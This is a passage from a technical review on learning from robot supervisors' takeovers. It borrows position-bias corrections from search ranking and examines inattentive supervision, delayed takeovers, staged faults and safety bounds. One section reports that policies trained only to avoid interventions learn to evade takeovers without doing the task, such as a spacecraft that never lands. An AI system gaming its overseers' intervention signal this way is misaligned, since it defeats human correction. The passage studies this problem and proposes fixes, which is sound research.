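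*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu et al., 2023) gives an extreme case in which this fails. If every result in the log appeared in circumstances that no other result shared, a model could score every result as perfectly relevant and attribute all differences in clicks to the circumstances. Its relevance estimates would be useless even though it predicted clicks exactly.

Chen and colleagues prove exactly when this kind of failure is impossible, assuming that the chance of a click is examination times relevance. In their graph, each dot is a position, or a combination of position and other circumstances that affect examination, and a line joins two dots if the same result appeared in both. The log determines relevance, up to a common multiplier, if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through others. If one result has appeared in positions 1 and 2 and another in positions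 2 and 3, all three positions are connected. If the results in position 3 never appear anywhere else, engineers could double the estimated examination there and halve those results' relevance without changing any predicted chance of a click.

Large logs can fail this test. Chen and colleagues found that the 20,704 combinations of position and result type in TianGong-ST, a public log of real searches, fall into 2,900 groups with no links between them. Recording more circumstances makes a model of examination more realistic but leaves fewer results to link those circumstances.

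A model can predict clicks well and still have this problem. In a simulation where the positions fell into two unconnected groups, a standard joint method predicted clicks almost perfectly, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with the truth. One well-chosen swap raised the correlation to 1.00. In general, *K* groups need only *K* − 1 swaps. When swaps are impossible, engineers can assume that examination is equal in two similar positions from different groups. This raised the correlation to 0.98 in the same simulation, but it works badly if the positions aren't alike.

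Hager and colleagues show that two-tower models can sometimes work without the same result appearing in different positions. If the relevance network gives similar scores to similar results, then two similar results in different positions can link those positions almost as well as one result that appeared in both. The more alike the results are, the smaller the possible error. This would help with robots, which never make exactly the same movement twice. However, with many inputs, few results may be alike, and a very flexible network may give quite different scores to those that are. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend fewer inputs and simpler networks when there are no random swaps.

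### The effect of a good earlier ranker

Even with all positions connected, joint estimation can overestimate the effect of position if the old ranking was good. The top position then gets many clicks because it holds the most relevant results, and a model that underestimates their relevance will attribute the extra clicks to the position. Luo and colleagues call this *propensity overestimation* and trace it to confounding, since a result's features affect both its position and whether people click on it. To correct for this, they first train a model to reproduce the old ranker's scores from those features. They then hold that part fixed while estimating the effect of position, and average the resulting examination estimates over all kinds of results.

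Hager and colleagues find this explanation incomplete, because a two-tower model already accounts for both features and position. They prove that the old ranker makes no difference if the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the positions are connected. It does harm when the model makes errors that vary with position. For example, if the old ranker used an unrecorded business rule that moved popular products to the top, the new model's features may not explain the extra clicks there, and the model raises its estimate of examination at those positions.

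Their simulations, based on data from Microsoft's Bing search engine, support this. With a correct model and some random rankings, the estimates of examination were accurate even under the strongest old ranker. With an incorrect model, the estimates were somewhat wrong even when all the rankings were random, and they got worse as the rankings became less random. Weighting each observation by one over the chance that the result appeared in that position removed most of this additional error, but not the error caused by the incorrect model. The weighting didn't help when each result always appeared in the same position. Hager and colleagues also advise engineers to check whether a model's prediction errors are related to where the old ranker placed results.

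*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't use examination estimates. It first predicts each result's position from its features. If the predicted position is fourth and the result appeared second, the difference of two places is the part of the ranking that the features don't explain. The method then trains a click model on the features and on terms that multiply each feature by this difference. When the model ranks new results, those terms are set to zero.

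On a Yahoo benchmark with simulated clicks, the method scored 0.801 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.789 for the best rival using the same type of ranker. It also beat its rivals on real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The proof requires the unexplained differences to be more spread out for some kinds of results than for others, which statistical tests confirmed on three datasets. It also requires the features to be unrelated to unrecorded influences on clicks. Islam and colleagues argue that this holds because engineers compute the features before users see the results. That reason seems insufficient, since a feature can be fixed in advance and still be correlated with something unrecorded, such as a well-known brand name.

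The method is of little use for a supervised robot because it needs a recorded rank as input and doesn't produce the estimate of the supervisor's attention that engineers need to calculate a fault rate.

### Attention has no recorded rank

A robot's software doesn't set or record how closely its supervisor is watching, and attention can vary a lot. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports that people felt sleepier, reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and involuntarily fell asleep more often when supervising a self-driving car than when driving themselves. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver was watching television on her phone. A log of takeovers would not have distinguished her inattention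 from a careful driver's decision not to intervene.

Engineers could use the time of day as a rough substitute for search rank. In the earlier example, the robot drew 90 takeovers from 1,000 stretches early in the evening and 30 from 1,000 late. If it did the same jobs with the same policy at both times, the owner was three times as likely to notice a fault early on. But a 10 per cent fault rate with attention of 0.9 and 0.3 fits the log as well as a 30 per cent fault rate with attention of 0.3 and 0.1. Unlike search engineers, robot engineers can't ignore the fact that the log leaves the absolute level of attention unknown.

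Attention also depends on what the robot is doing. Suppose the owner watches closely when the robot carries a glass and barely looks when it carries a fork. In 1,000 stretches of each, the owner takes over 180 times with glasses and 15 times with forks. All of these explanations fit:

| | Glasses: unacceptable | Glasses: noticed | Forks: unacceptable | Forks: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 20% | 90% | 5% | 30% |
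| Owner always watches | 18% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |
| Owner ignores forks | 18% | 100% | 50% | 3% |

Under the last explanation, the robot is actually worse at carrying forks than glasses. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the two kinds of attention are unconnected dots, because the supervisor never watches the robot carry a glass the way they watch it carry a fork. A search engine can change how much attention a result gets by moving it down the page, but a robot can't change how closely it is watched by making a glass look like a fork.

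Recording which object the robot carries would let engineers treat glasses and forks separately, but the owner may also look up because a particular glass has started to wobble. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, point out that the usual click model makes an unstated assumption that rules this out. The chance of a click is always the chance that the user saw the item multiplied by the chance that it was relevant given that they saw it. Click models replace the second factor with the chance that the item was relevant whether or not the user saw it, which is valid only if seeing an item is independent of its relevance after engineers have accounted for everything they recorded.

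The error can be large. Of the 1,000 stretches with glasses, 200 are unacceptable. Suppose the owner watches 90 per cent of these, because trouble attracts attention, and 40 per cent of the 800 acceptable ones. The owner then watches 500 of the 1,000 stretches and takes over 180 times. Dividing 180 by the average attention of 0.5 gives 360 faults, although there were only 200. The right divisor is 0.9, the share of faults that the owner noticed. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) likewise acknowledge in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that inverse propensity weighting fails when something unrecorded affects both what people see and what they want, even if the propensities are exact.

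Xu and colleagues respond by training a recommender against the least favourable pattern of exposure within set limits. An engineer with a takeover log could more simply report a range. If the owner noticed between 50 and 95 per cent of the faults, 180 takeovers imply about 190 to 360 faults. Narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the log.

### Four sources of outside evidence

| Method | Main cost | Likely error |
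|---|---|---|
| Gaze tracking | Equipment and loss of privacy | A look doesn't always mean that the person noticed the fault |
| Reviewing random silent stretches | Hours of watching mostly good behaviour | The reviewer's view and standards differ from the owner's |
| Staged faults | A simulator or altered video | Faults look artificial or make people more alert |
| Random screen placement | Less attention for some robots that need it | Gives ratios, not levels |

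**Gaze tracking** is the only one of these that provides a continuous record. Its clearest use is to identify times when the owner wasn't watching. If an owner was facing away while a glass slid quietly towards the edge, their failure to take over almost certainly wasn't a sign of approval. Engineers could give that stretch no weight, even without knowing the owner's average attention.

Looking at the robot is weaker evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments that used eye movements to study how, when and why people miss prohibited items in X-ray images of bags. People can look at a bag or a robot without noticing a problem, as most participants in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study did when they missed the robot's wrong turn. Eye-trackers also fail to record some looks, as in the study of Google users, and a supervisor may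 hear a fault without looking.

Engineers can't calibrate gaze measurements on people who are operating the robot themselves, either. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that when a car steers itself, gaze no longer guides the driver's hands. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues where drivers with automatic steering drove less steadily after taking over, even though they had looked further ahead than drivers who steered, which sounds like good supervision.

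**Reviewing random silent stretches** is a more direct way to measure the share of faults the owner noticed. In the late-evening example, the owner took over 30 times and stayed silent through 970 stretches, 70 of them unacceptable. An engineer who reviewed 200 randomly chosen silent stretches would find about 14 faults on average. Scaled up to all 970, that gives about 70 silent faults, so the owner took over in about 30 of 100 faulty stretches. Sampling error would leave a range of roughly 23 to 43 per cent. If each stretch lasts 30 seconds, the review takes an hour and 40 minutes.

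Reviewing a random sample works even if the owner watches risky scenes more closely, because the owner's attention doesn't affect which scenes the reviewer sees. It also provides the multiplier that joint estimation can't. The sample must be random because hand-picked mistakes can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are.

The review doesn't separate missed faults from tolerated ones, but a corrected fault rate doesn't depend on the difference. A bigger problem is that the reviewer may apply a stricter standard than the owner, or may not see a hairline crack on video. Reviews also become inefficient as the robot improves. If 1 per cent of stretches were unacceptable and the owner noticed 30 per cent of those, a sample of 200 silent stretches would contain no faults about one time in four. Reviewing more of the stretches that look risky, and weighting them to compensate, would help.

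**Staged faults** are common in airport security. Screeners rarely see a real weapon, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds X-ray images of weapons and explosives to images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot an artificial threat learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training. Because the location of each artificial threat is known, the system can also identify the ones a screener missed.

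Engineers could run similar tests on a supervisor who watches a robot by video. If the software inserted 50 faults and the supervisor reacted in time to 35, the estimated chance of catching a fault would be 70 per cent, give or take 13 points. To test an owner in the same room, engineers would have to use a simulator or let the robot make real mistakes. The failures that Jiang and colleagues built into their tunnels were staged faults of this kind, but their participants had nothing else to do, so their vigilance is a poor guide to that of an owner who is cooking.

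Artificial faults can make a supervisor seem more or less attentive than they are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some artificial threats look unrealistic because of visible flaws or implausible contents. An unrealistic fault may be easier to spot than a real one, which would make the supervisor seem more attentive. In a simulator, people may not bother to react to a fault because nothing real will break, which would make them seem less attentive.

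Testing supervisors with staged faults may also change how closely they watch. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is the low-prevalence effect in the paper's title. The experiments examine whether artificial targets make people better at finding real ones, and whether any improvement extends to targets that look different or depends on the feedback. If staged faults do keep supervisors alert, an estimate of their attention made during the tests would be too high for a robot that runs without them. Engineers could avoid this by running the tests continuously, as airports do. The low-prevalence effect also suggests that supervisors will miss a larger share of faults as the robot improves, so an estimate from the first month shouldn't be reused months later, such as in the sixth.

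**Random screen placement** is the closest counterpart to a swap experiment. Suppose one person supervises four robots on four screens, and the software shuffles the robots between screens every hour. Each screen then shows the same mix of behaviour on average. If the middle screen has 60 takeovers per 1,000 stretches and the far one has 24, the supervisor is 0.4 times as likely to catch a fault on the far screen as on the middle one. With so few takeovers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.64. No published study appears to have used this method with robots.

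As with search results, this method estimates only the ratio of the supervisor's attention between screens. Reviewing a random sample of the stretches without takeovers on one screen would give the absolute level for all of them. But one ratio may not fit every fault, since a supervisor might catch a falling glass on any screen but a badly placed fork only on the middle one. The method also carries a safety risk, because some robots will be on the far screen when they need help.

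In a home, where there are no screens to shuffle, the robot could instead chime at random moments to ask for the owner's attention. Comparing how often the owner takes over after a chime and at other random moments would show how much paying closer attention increases takeovers, but not how many faults the owner still misses after a chime.

Companies with several supervisors could also use swaps that have already happened, by comparing takeovers when different people supervised the same version of a policy. As with intervention harvesting, this works only if the supervisors received the same mix of jobs, so it fails if the most careful person always gets the glassware.

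### Operators and the policies they trained

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, show why it matters that supervisors watch the same policy. In their system, a person takes over a robot arm by touching the grips of a hand-guided replica. The system follows HG-DAgger's rule of keeping only the human's steps for training. Across eight tasks, the time people spent in control per episode fell by 72 per cent over four rounds of training. Tests without human help confirmed that the policies had improved, with average success rising from 26 to 94 per cent.

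In a separate study, three operators with different amounts of experience each trained an arm to hang a mug on a rack. Each supervised 25 episodes in each of three rounds, or 225 episodes in all. Ai and colleagues report the share of the time that each operator was in control, accumulated over all rounds so far. If episodes were about equally long, these figures also imply an average for the last two rounds:

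| Operator | Share in round 1 | Cumulative share after round 3 | Implied average for rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 11.8% | about 10% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 19.9% | about 13% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 14.7% | about 14% |

After three rounds, operator 2 still has the highest cumulative share, but only because of the first round. In the later rounds, operator 3 was probably in control slightly more.

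Operator 2 may have watched more closely than the others in round 1, assuming that all three started with the same policy. But operator 2 may also have been less tolerant of clumsy movements, or have held on longer after each takeover. The system also keeps the person in control for half a second after they let go, about 2 per cent of a typical 23-second episode. Ten short touches would therefore add more to the share than one long correction of the same total length, even if both fixed one fault.

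From round 2 onwards, each operator supervised a policy that had learned from their own corrections. Operator 2's many corrections may have produced a better policy, which then needed less help. Operator 2 may also have grown used to the robot or tired of watching it. Operator 3's share hardly fell, perhaps because the policy improved little or perhaps because operator 3 started to intervene over smaller faults. Ai and colleagues also count episodes without any takeover, which made up 40 to 55 per cent of each operator's total by the end. But that count, like the share, depends on the operator's attention and standards, so it can't separate their effects from those of the policy's quality.

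This is the same problem as unconnected positions, with operators in place of positions and policies in place of search results. The starting policy links the three operators in round 1, but that link helps with later rounds only if their attention and standards stayed the same. Otherwise, each operator's later takeovers could reflect a good policy under strict supervision, a poor policy under lenient supervision, or anything in between.

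To separate the two, the operators could exchange policies. Operator 1 might supervise some episodes with operator 2's policy, and operator 2 some with operator 3's, without knowing whose policy it was. Two such exchanges are enough in principle to link three operators, but more would be better because 25 episodes give a noisy estimate and operators who trained a policy may have learned to anticipate its mistakes. The comparison would show only how readily each operator takes over relative to the others. Somebody would still have to review the stretches without takeovers to find out how many faults all three let pass.

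## Time, interrupted trajectories and unequal costs

A search result stays the same whether or not the user clicks on the one above it, and each click belongs to one result. With a robot, each action changes the situation for the next. A supervisor may take over because of something that happened several seconds earlier, and the takeover cuts off the behaviour that engineers want to judge. These differences complicate applying bias corrections from search to robots, even if engineers know exactly when the supervisor was watching.

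### Takeovers that come late

The rule that a takeover requires the owner to be watching and the robot to be behaving unacceptably assumes that both happen at the same time. If the owner needs two seconds to react, the takeover may occur during a later, harmless movement. Dividing the takeover by the probability that the owner was watching then gives more weight to the wrong movement.

A delay between a fault and the takeover hardly affects an estimate of the fault rate. If engineers cut the log into 30-second stretches and faults occur evenly throughout, a two-second delay moves about one takeover in 15 into the next stretch and leaves the total unchanged. The delay matters more for training, because the policy has to learn which action to change.

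EIL marks only a short window of steps before each takeover as bad, so when a takeover comes late, it can miss the mistake that caused it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) considers longer and more variable delays. In its example, a robot veers off its path and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot can learn from this takeover how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path. A longer window would include the original mistake along with many harmless steps. In the 100-step kitchen episode, the arm starts to drift at step 70 and the owner takes over at step 80, so a 30-step window would contain 20 harmless steps and 10 bad ones.

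Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, works out which steps in the window to blame. It assumes that the supervisor adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over when the total passes a threshold that is higher when the supervisor is distracted. The supervisor rates each takeover from 1 to 4, at the time or afterwards. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, a 2 means it would have crashed within ten steps or had made another significant mistake, a 3 means it needed help immediately, and a 4 means the takeover came too late.

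The algorithm uses these ratings as thresholds to decide which stretches of behaviour it can compare. Suppose one stretch ended in a takeover with a threshold of 3, and another had no takeover and a threshold of 2. The total error was above 3 in the first and below 2 in the second, so the first was worse. If the second had a threshold of 4 instead, either stretch could have the larger total, so the algorithm would not compare them. A neural network learns a cost for each step from many comparable pairs, and the policy learns to avoid high-cost steps while imitating the supervisor's corrections.

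This treats a distracted supervisor's silence as weaker evidence, much as weighting by attention does. But a supervisor who isn't looking has no threshold. The ratings also mix lateness with severity, since a glass that slips suddenly may get a 3 even if the owner reacts at once.

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car in three traffic scenes. On a four-lane highway, where they collected over 2,200 takeovers, 34 per cent of the new method's test drives ended in a crash or another serious driving error, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger and 100 per cent for EIL. They attribute EIL's result to its assumption that the car was driving acceptably whenever nobody took over, which made it too optimistic when takeovers came late. Some of the new method's advantage came from extra unsupervised drives, without which its failure rate was 50 per cent. The failure rate also rose,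 to 58 per cent, when the researchers replaced careful ratings with the thresholds they had asked supervisors to aim for.

The gains were smaller in the other scenes. At an intersection, the new method failed in 40 per cent of drives and HG-DAgger in 45 per cent, and the two methods completed about the same number of turns.

Delay also hurts algorithms that ignore silence. In a test with a simulated humanoid and a simulated supervisor, HG-DAgger's average score fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones, with the same amount of data.

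### What the robot would have done next

After a takeover, nobody sees what the robot would have done. This makes it hard for engineers to know how often it would finish a job, or break something, if they left it alone.

Uninterrupted runs could be given extra weight to represent the interrupted ones. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 2 per cent at every step. Only 13 per cent of runs get through 100 steps without one (0.98¹⁰⁰), so each of those has to count as about 7.5 runs. A run that gets through 200 steps counts as 57, and one that gets through 300 counts as 429. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, note that the variance of such methods grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas weighting is among the best approaches when each decision is independent of the others.

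The propensity here is the chance that the supervisor did not take over. An attentive supervisor therefore makes it easier to count faults but harder to learn what they would have led to.

The weights also assume that the uninterrupted runs resemble the interrupted ones. If the owner stops nine out of ten runs along the edge of the counter, the remaining run counts as ten. But the owner may have let that run continue because the robot had an unusually firm grip on the glass, which would make the run a poor guide to the other nine.

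*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative, in which the self-driving car company Waymo replays takeovers in simulation. The simulator starts with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and runs the software that was in the car at the time. If the simulated car would overlap with another road user's recorded path, Waymo repeats the simulation with a model of how that person would have braked or swerved.

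The data cover 6.1 million miles with trained operators and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the operators had not taken over. According to the simulations, more than 99.9 per cent of takeovers prevented no contact. However, five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated, so a count of actual collisions would have missed most of the serious cases.

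Schwall and colleagues caution that the simulations are not definitive. They cover only the few seconds after a takeover, and the model gives one fixed response to each situation although real drivers vary.

Neural networks that generate video could do the same job without a hand-built simulator, but they can leave out things that really happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks that predict what a car's camera would show after a given action. The researchers gave them footage up to a certain moment and had them predict what would have followed if the car had braked or accelerated instead. The networks often left out events such as another car emerging from a side street, because nothing in the earlier footage showed it coming.

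The researchers scored 186 simulated cases from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (it matches the correct video). The two networks averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers also used footage of what had actually happened next, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Robot engineers should therefore keep recording after a takeover. But these predictions covered only one second, during which the other vehicles followed a script. In a kitchen, the later footage would show the owner moving the arm, and the simulator would have to undo all the effects of that movement.

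In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a robot using predictions of where it is heading. Their software shows the supervisor where the robot would go if it kept repeating its current action. If the supervisor takes over, the algorithm assumes they would make the same correction in each of the next *L* predicted situations, and trains the robot to prefer that correction to its own action in each one. The robot thus learns about dangerous situations it never reached.

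A small *L* leaves out some of the danger, while a large one applies the correction where it no longer fits. For example, moving a glass to the left may avoid a cupboard door now but hit the wall ten steps later. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the robot can perform than the person. This limit depends on both kinds of error, so *L* has to balance them. In driving and robot-arm simulators, with both real and simulated supervisors, their method needed fewer demonstrations than earlier methods.

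### Situations in which the supervisor always takes over

If the owner takes over whenever the robot carries a knife towards a child, no run shows what the robot would have done, so there is no outcome to weight. Similarly, nobody can click on the sixth result when a search page shows only five.

Inverse propensity weighting can go badly wrong when a new policy chooses actions that the old system never took. Sachdeva and colleagues explain that these actions add nothing to the new policy's estimated score. If scores are penalties between −1 and 0, untried actions are therefore treated as if they earned the best possible score. Suppose a good policy has a true average of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy chooses untried actions 60 per cent of the time, and each would earn −1, weighting leaves out −0.6 of its score and rates both policies at −0.1. More data of the same kind would not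 help. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) still lists rarely tried actions and unstable weights among the main obstacles to learning from logs.

A search engine can collect the missing data on hidden results by occasionally showing them. In *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) simulate an engine that keeps its first four results and fills the fifth place at random. They divide each click by the chance that the user would examine that result, averaged over all the rankings the engine could have shown. With 24 candidates, each of the 20 results outside the top four has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in fifth place. If one user in five looks there, the chance of examination is 1 per cent, so one click counts as 100.

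With 100 million simulated clicks, this method learned about as well from five visible results as from complete lists. The same random choice of results helped little when the weighting didn't account for it.

The equivalent for a robot would be to let a dangerous movement continue in a random share of runs. This would be too dangerous to try with a knife near a child, but engineers could use a blunt dummy knife and a doll. Harmless objects might also make supervisors hold back without being told to, since Korkmaz and Bıyık expect people to take over less when a mistake would have less serious consequences. However, a dry plastic cup doesn't slip like a wet glass, so the robot's behaviour with the cup may not show what it would do with the glass.

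Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, try to correct for hidden results without showing them. They adapt a method that the economist James Heckman developed for problems such as estimating how education affects wages when only people with jobs have wages to record. It has two stages:

1. Using the features of every candidate, shown or hidden, a model estimates the chance Φ(*z*) that the engine showed it.
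2. Another model predicts clicks on the shown results from their features and an extra term, λ = φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where φ is the height of the normal curve.

A result with a 90 per cent chance of appearing has a λ of about 0.2, and one with a 10 per cent chance has a λ of about 1.8. If an unlikely result appeared, something missing from the features probably helped it appear, and λ estimates how much. The same unrecorded quality may attract clicks, and including λ keeps the model from attributing those clicks to the recorded features.

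In tests with simulated clicks, the method beat inverse propensity weighting when position bias was absent or moderate, but did worse when the bias was severe. The method assumes that users see everything the engine shows.

For a robot, the first stage would predict whether the supervisor lets a run continue, and the second would predict how the run ends. Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both stages, so their correction relies heavily on the assumption that unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution. Economists prefer to include a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Placing robots on screens at random would provide one, because moving a robot to a far screen changes the chance of a takeover but not what the robot would have done. If the supervisor takes over in a given situation whichever screen the robot is on, the estimate for that situation is still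 an extrapolation from others.

### Policies that avoid takeovers without doing the job

Knowing exactly what a supervisor notices can help engineers work out which of a robot's actions are acceptable, but not which ones get the job done. A spacecraft that never tries to land, for example, can avoid every takeover even if its supervisor notices everything. Search engines don't have this problem, because engineers who know how relevant each result is can rank the results.

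Pronovost and colleagues explain this with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in space, and all possible policies together form a solid with flat sides. The expected number of takeovers increases steadily in one direction. If that direction is up and the solid rests on a table, the policies with the fewest expected takeovers are the points touching the table.

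There may be only one policy that best avoids takeovers, or many that avoid them equally well. Pronovost and colleagues call this set of equally good policies the *minimal-intervention face*. The more these policies differ in true performance, the less informative the supervisor's takeovers are.

RLIF, which penalises the robot for each takeover, has no information about which policy on the face does the job. Its learning algorithm simply favours policies with more random actions. Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which also uses the *prior policy*, meaning the one the robot had before this training. Engineers often train the prior policy on demonstrations. RIFT looks for the policy with the highest value of

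−(takeovers) − ω × (difference from the prior policy)

The difference adds up, over all steps, how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior policy's. The constant ω is small, usually 0.001 in the experiments. As ω approaches zero, RIFT's solution approaches the policy on the face that differs least from the prior policy. A prior policy that lands clumsily can thus steer the spacecraft towards the ground, while the new policy learns from the takeovers not to descend too fast.

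Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this formula has no more expected takeovers than the prior policy, and that it has fewer unless the prior policy already has the minimum possible number. The proof doesn't guarantee that the new policy does the task better. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies on the face can suit every possible task.

All the supervisors in their experiments were simulated. When the supervisor took over only in response to fast descents near the ground, RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. When the supervisor took over only in response to certain horizontal movements, some of RIFT's spacecraft crashed, because no takeover had penalised a fast descent.

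The researchers also made the supervisor less reliable:

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Takes over 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Makes a false takeover in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
| Makes a false takeover in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 90% of bad steps | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad steps | 20% | 95% |

RIFT tolerated missed takeovers well because they only reduce the average penalty. If the supervisor misses 90 per cent of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step falls from 1 to 0.1. False takeovers did more damage because they also end the run and hide what would have followed.

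This is weaker evidence about inattentive people than it seems. The simulated supervisor had an independent chance of noticing a fault at every step, so even if it missed 99 per cent of bad steps, it would catch a fault lasting 50 steps about 40 per cent of the time. An owner in another room would miss all 50 steps. The simulated supervisor was also equally likely to miss every kind of bad step, whereas real people may consistently overlook quiet faults.

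RIFT also needs a prior policy that contains useful information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy only to avoid takeovers, it succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT did not improve it. Sachdeva and colleagues similarly found it effective to limit how often a new policy learned from logs may choose actions that the old system never took. Both methods stay close to existing behaviour, so they may carry over its unnoticed faults.

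The learning algorithm also must not treat an interruption as the natural end of the task. If it does, the robot loses all later rewards and learns to avoid takeovers above all else. In one test, this made the success rate collapse even though takeovers carried no penalty. RIFT instead estimates the value of the situation the robot had reached when it was interrupted and includes that value in training.

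Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls, so real supervisors might not let a spacecraft hover forever. Such takeovers would rule out many idle policies, but not fast, careless ones.

### When some mistakes cost far more than others

An unnoticed dangerous movement can do far more harm than a missed search result, and engineers can account for this when they choose which silent stretches to use as good examples. Suppose training on a bad example does 20 times as much harm as discarding a good one. A silent stretch is then worth using only if the chance that it was bad is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. In the early-and-late example, 1.1 per cent of the silent early stretches and 7.2 per cent of the silent late ones were unacceptable, so engineers should keep only the early ones, whereas weighting by attention would have kept both.

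To decide whether a robot is safe, engineers need an upper bound rather than an unbiased estimate. The upper bound is a figure that will probably be at least as high as the true rate of danger. Engineers have only one log, and in a single log the unbiased estimate for a rare danger is usually too low. If one silent stretch in 1,000 contains a dangerous movement, a random sample of 200 stretches contains none 82 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

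If a reviewer finds no dangerous movements in *n* independent stretches, the 95 per cent upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If a sample contains no dangerous movements, the upper bound on their rate is the rate at which such a sample would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues give bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 robot trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50.

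Suppose the kitchen robot's log contains 10,000 silent stretches of 30 seconds. A reviewer watches 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing dangerous. The upper bound is 1 per cent, so the log could still contain about 100 dangerous movements. If the reviewer had found one dangerous movement in the 300, the bound would be 1.6 per cent. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, the reviewer would have to watch 2,995 stretches, about 25 hours of video, and find no dangerous movements.

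*CORE-RL* (2026) certifies a policy only if this kind of upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than a limit that engineers have chosen. The limit reflects how much risk they accept, while the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a small sample. For a household robot, the limit for misplaced forks could be much higher than the limit for movements that might injure someone. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) instead develops a lower bound on the success rate and tries to make it as tight as possible with few trials.

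The calculation assumes that the stretches are independent. Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot ran continuously. If the 300 stretches came from ten evenings and the robot behaved the same way throughout each evening, the sample would amount to only ten observations and the bound would be 26 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every dangerous movement on video. If they catch only 80 per cent of them, the original bound of 1 per cent rises to about 1.2 per cent.

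Lawyers use a similar check when software helps them find documents relevant to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how they sample unreviewed documents to estimate what share is relevant. A sample of 2,399 became popular because it gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. That margin is too wide for estimating how often rare dangerous movements occur. However, if a sample of that size contained no dangerous movements, the upper bound on their rate would be about 0.12 per cent.

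*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that the possible error has no limit if reviewers know or can guess how someone previously classified the documents. Someone reviewing a robot's recordings may likewise assume that nothing went wrong if they know the owner stayed silent. Engineers could mix clips in which the owner stayed silent with clips that end just before a takeover, without telling the reviewer which are which.

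Engineers could also review only the riskiest stretches. Suppose the robot carried glass or knives in 1,000 of the 10,000 silent stretches, and nothing it did in the others could hurt anyone. Reviewing 300 of those 1,000 without finding a dangerous movement would give an upper bound of about ten dangerous movements in the whole log, instead of 100. But a robot can also hit someone with an empty gripper, so they would have to justify leaving out the other 9,000.

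A bound on silent stretches leaves out everything the supervisor stopped, so it doesn't show how dangerous the robot would be without a supervisor. If the log also contains 150 stretches with takeovers, engineers could cautiously count all of them as dangerous. Adding the 100 possible dangerous movements among the silent stretches gives 250 in 10,150, or about 2.5 per cent. Simulations like Waymo's could lower this figure by showing which takeovers were unnecessary, as long as engineers allowed for errors in the simulations.

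## Testing corrections on simulated and real people

The proofs behind these corrections hold only if people behave as the underlying models assume. To test whether a correction helps in practice, researchers have to train one system with it and one without, then judge both by something other than the biased feedback. Search researchers have done this several times, with conflicting results, but nobody appears to have done it for a robot whose supervisor sometimes looks away.

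### Simulated clicks

Most tests in search start from a public set of results that experts have rated for relevance, and a program plays the user. Joachims and colleagues used ratings from Yahoo. They trained a weak ranker on 1 per cent of the ratings to stand in for an existing search engine. The program then examined the result at rank *k* with probability

(1/*k*)^η

where a higher η makes attention fall faster down the page. With η at 1, the third result had a one in three chance. In the main test, the program clicked on every relevant result it examined and on one in ten of the irrelevant ones.

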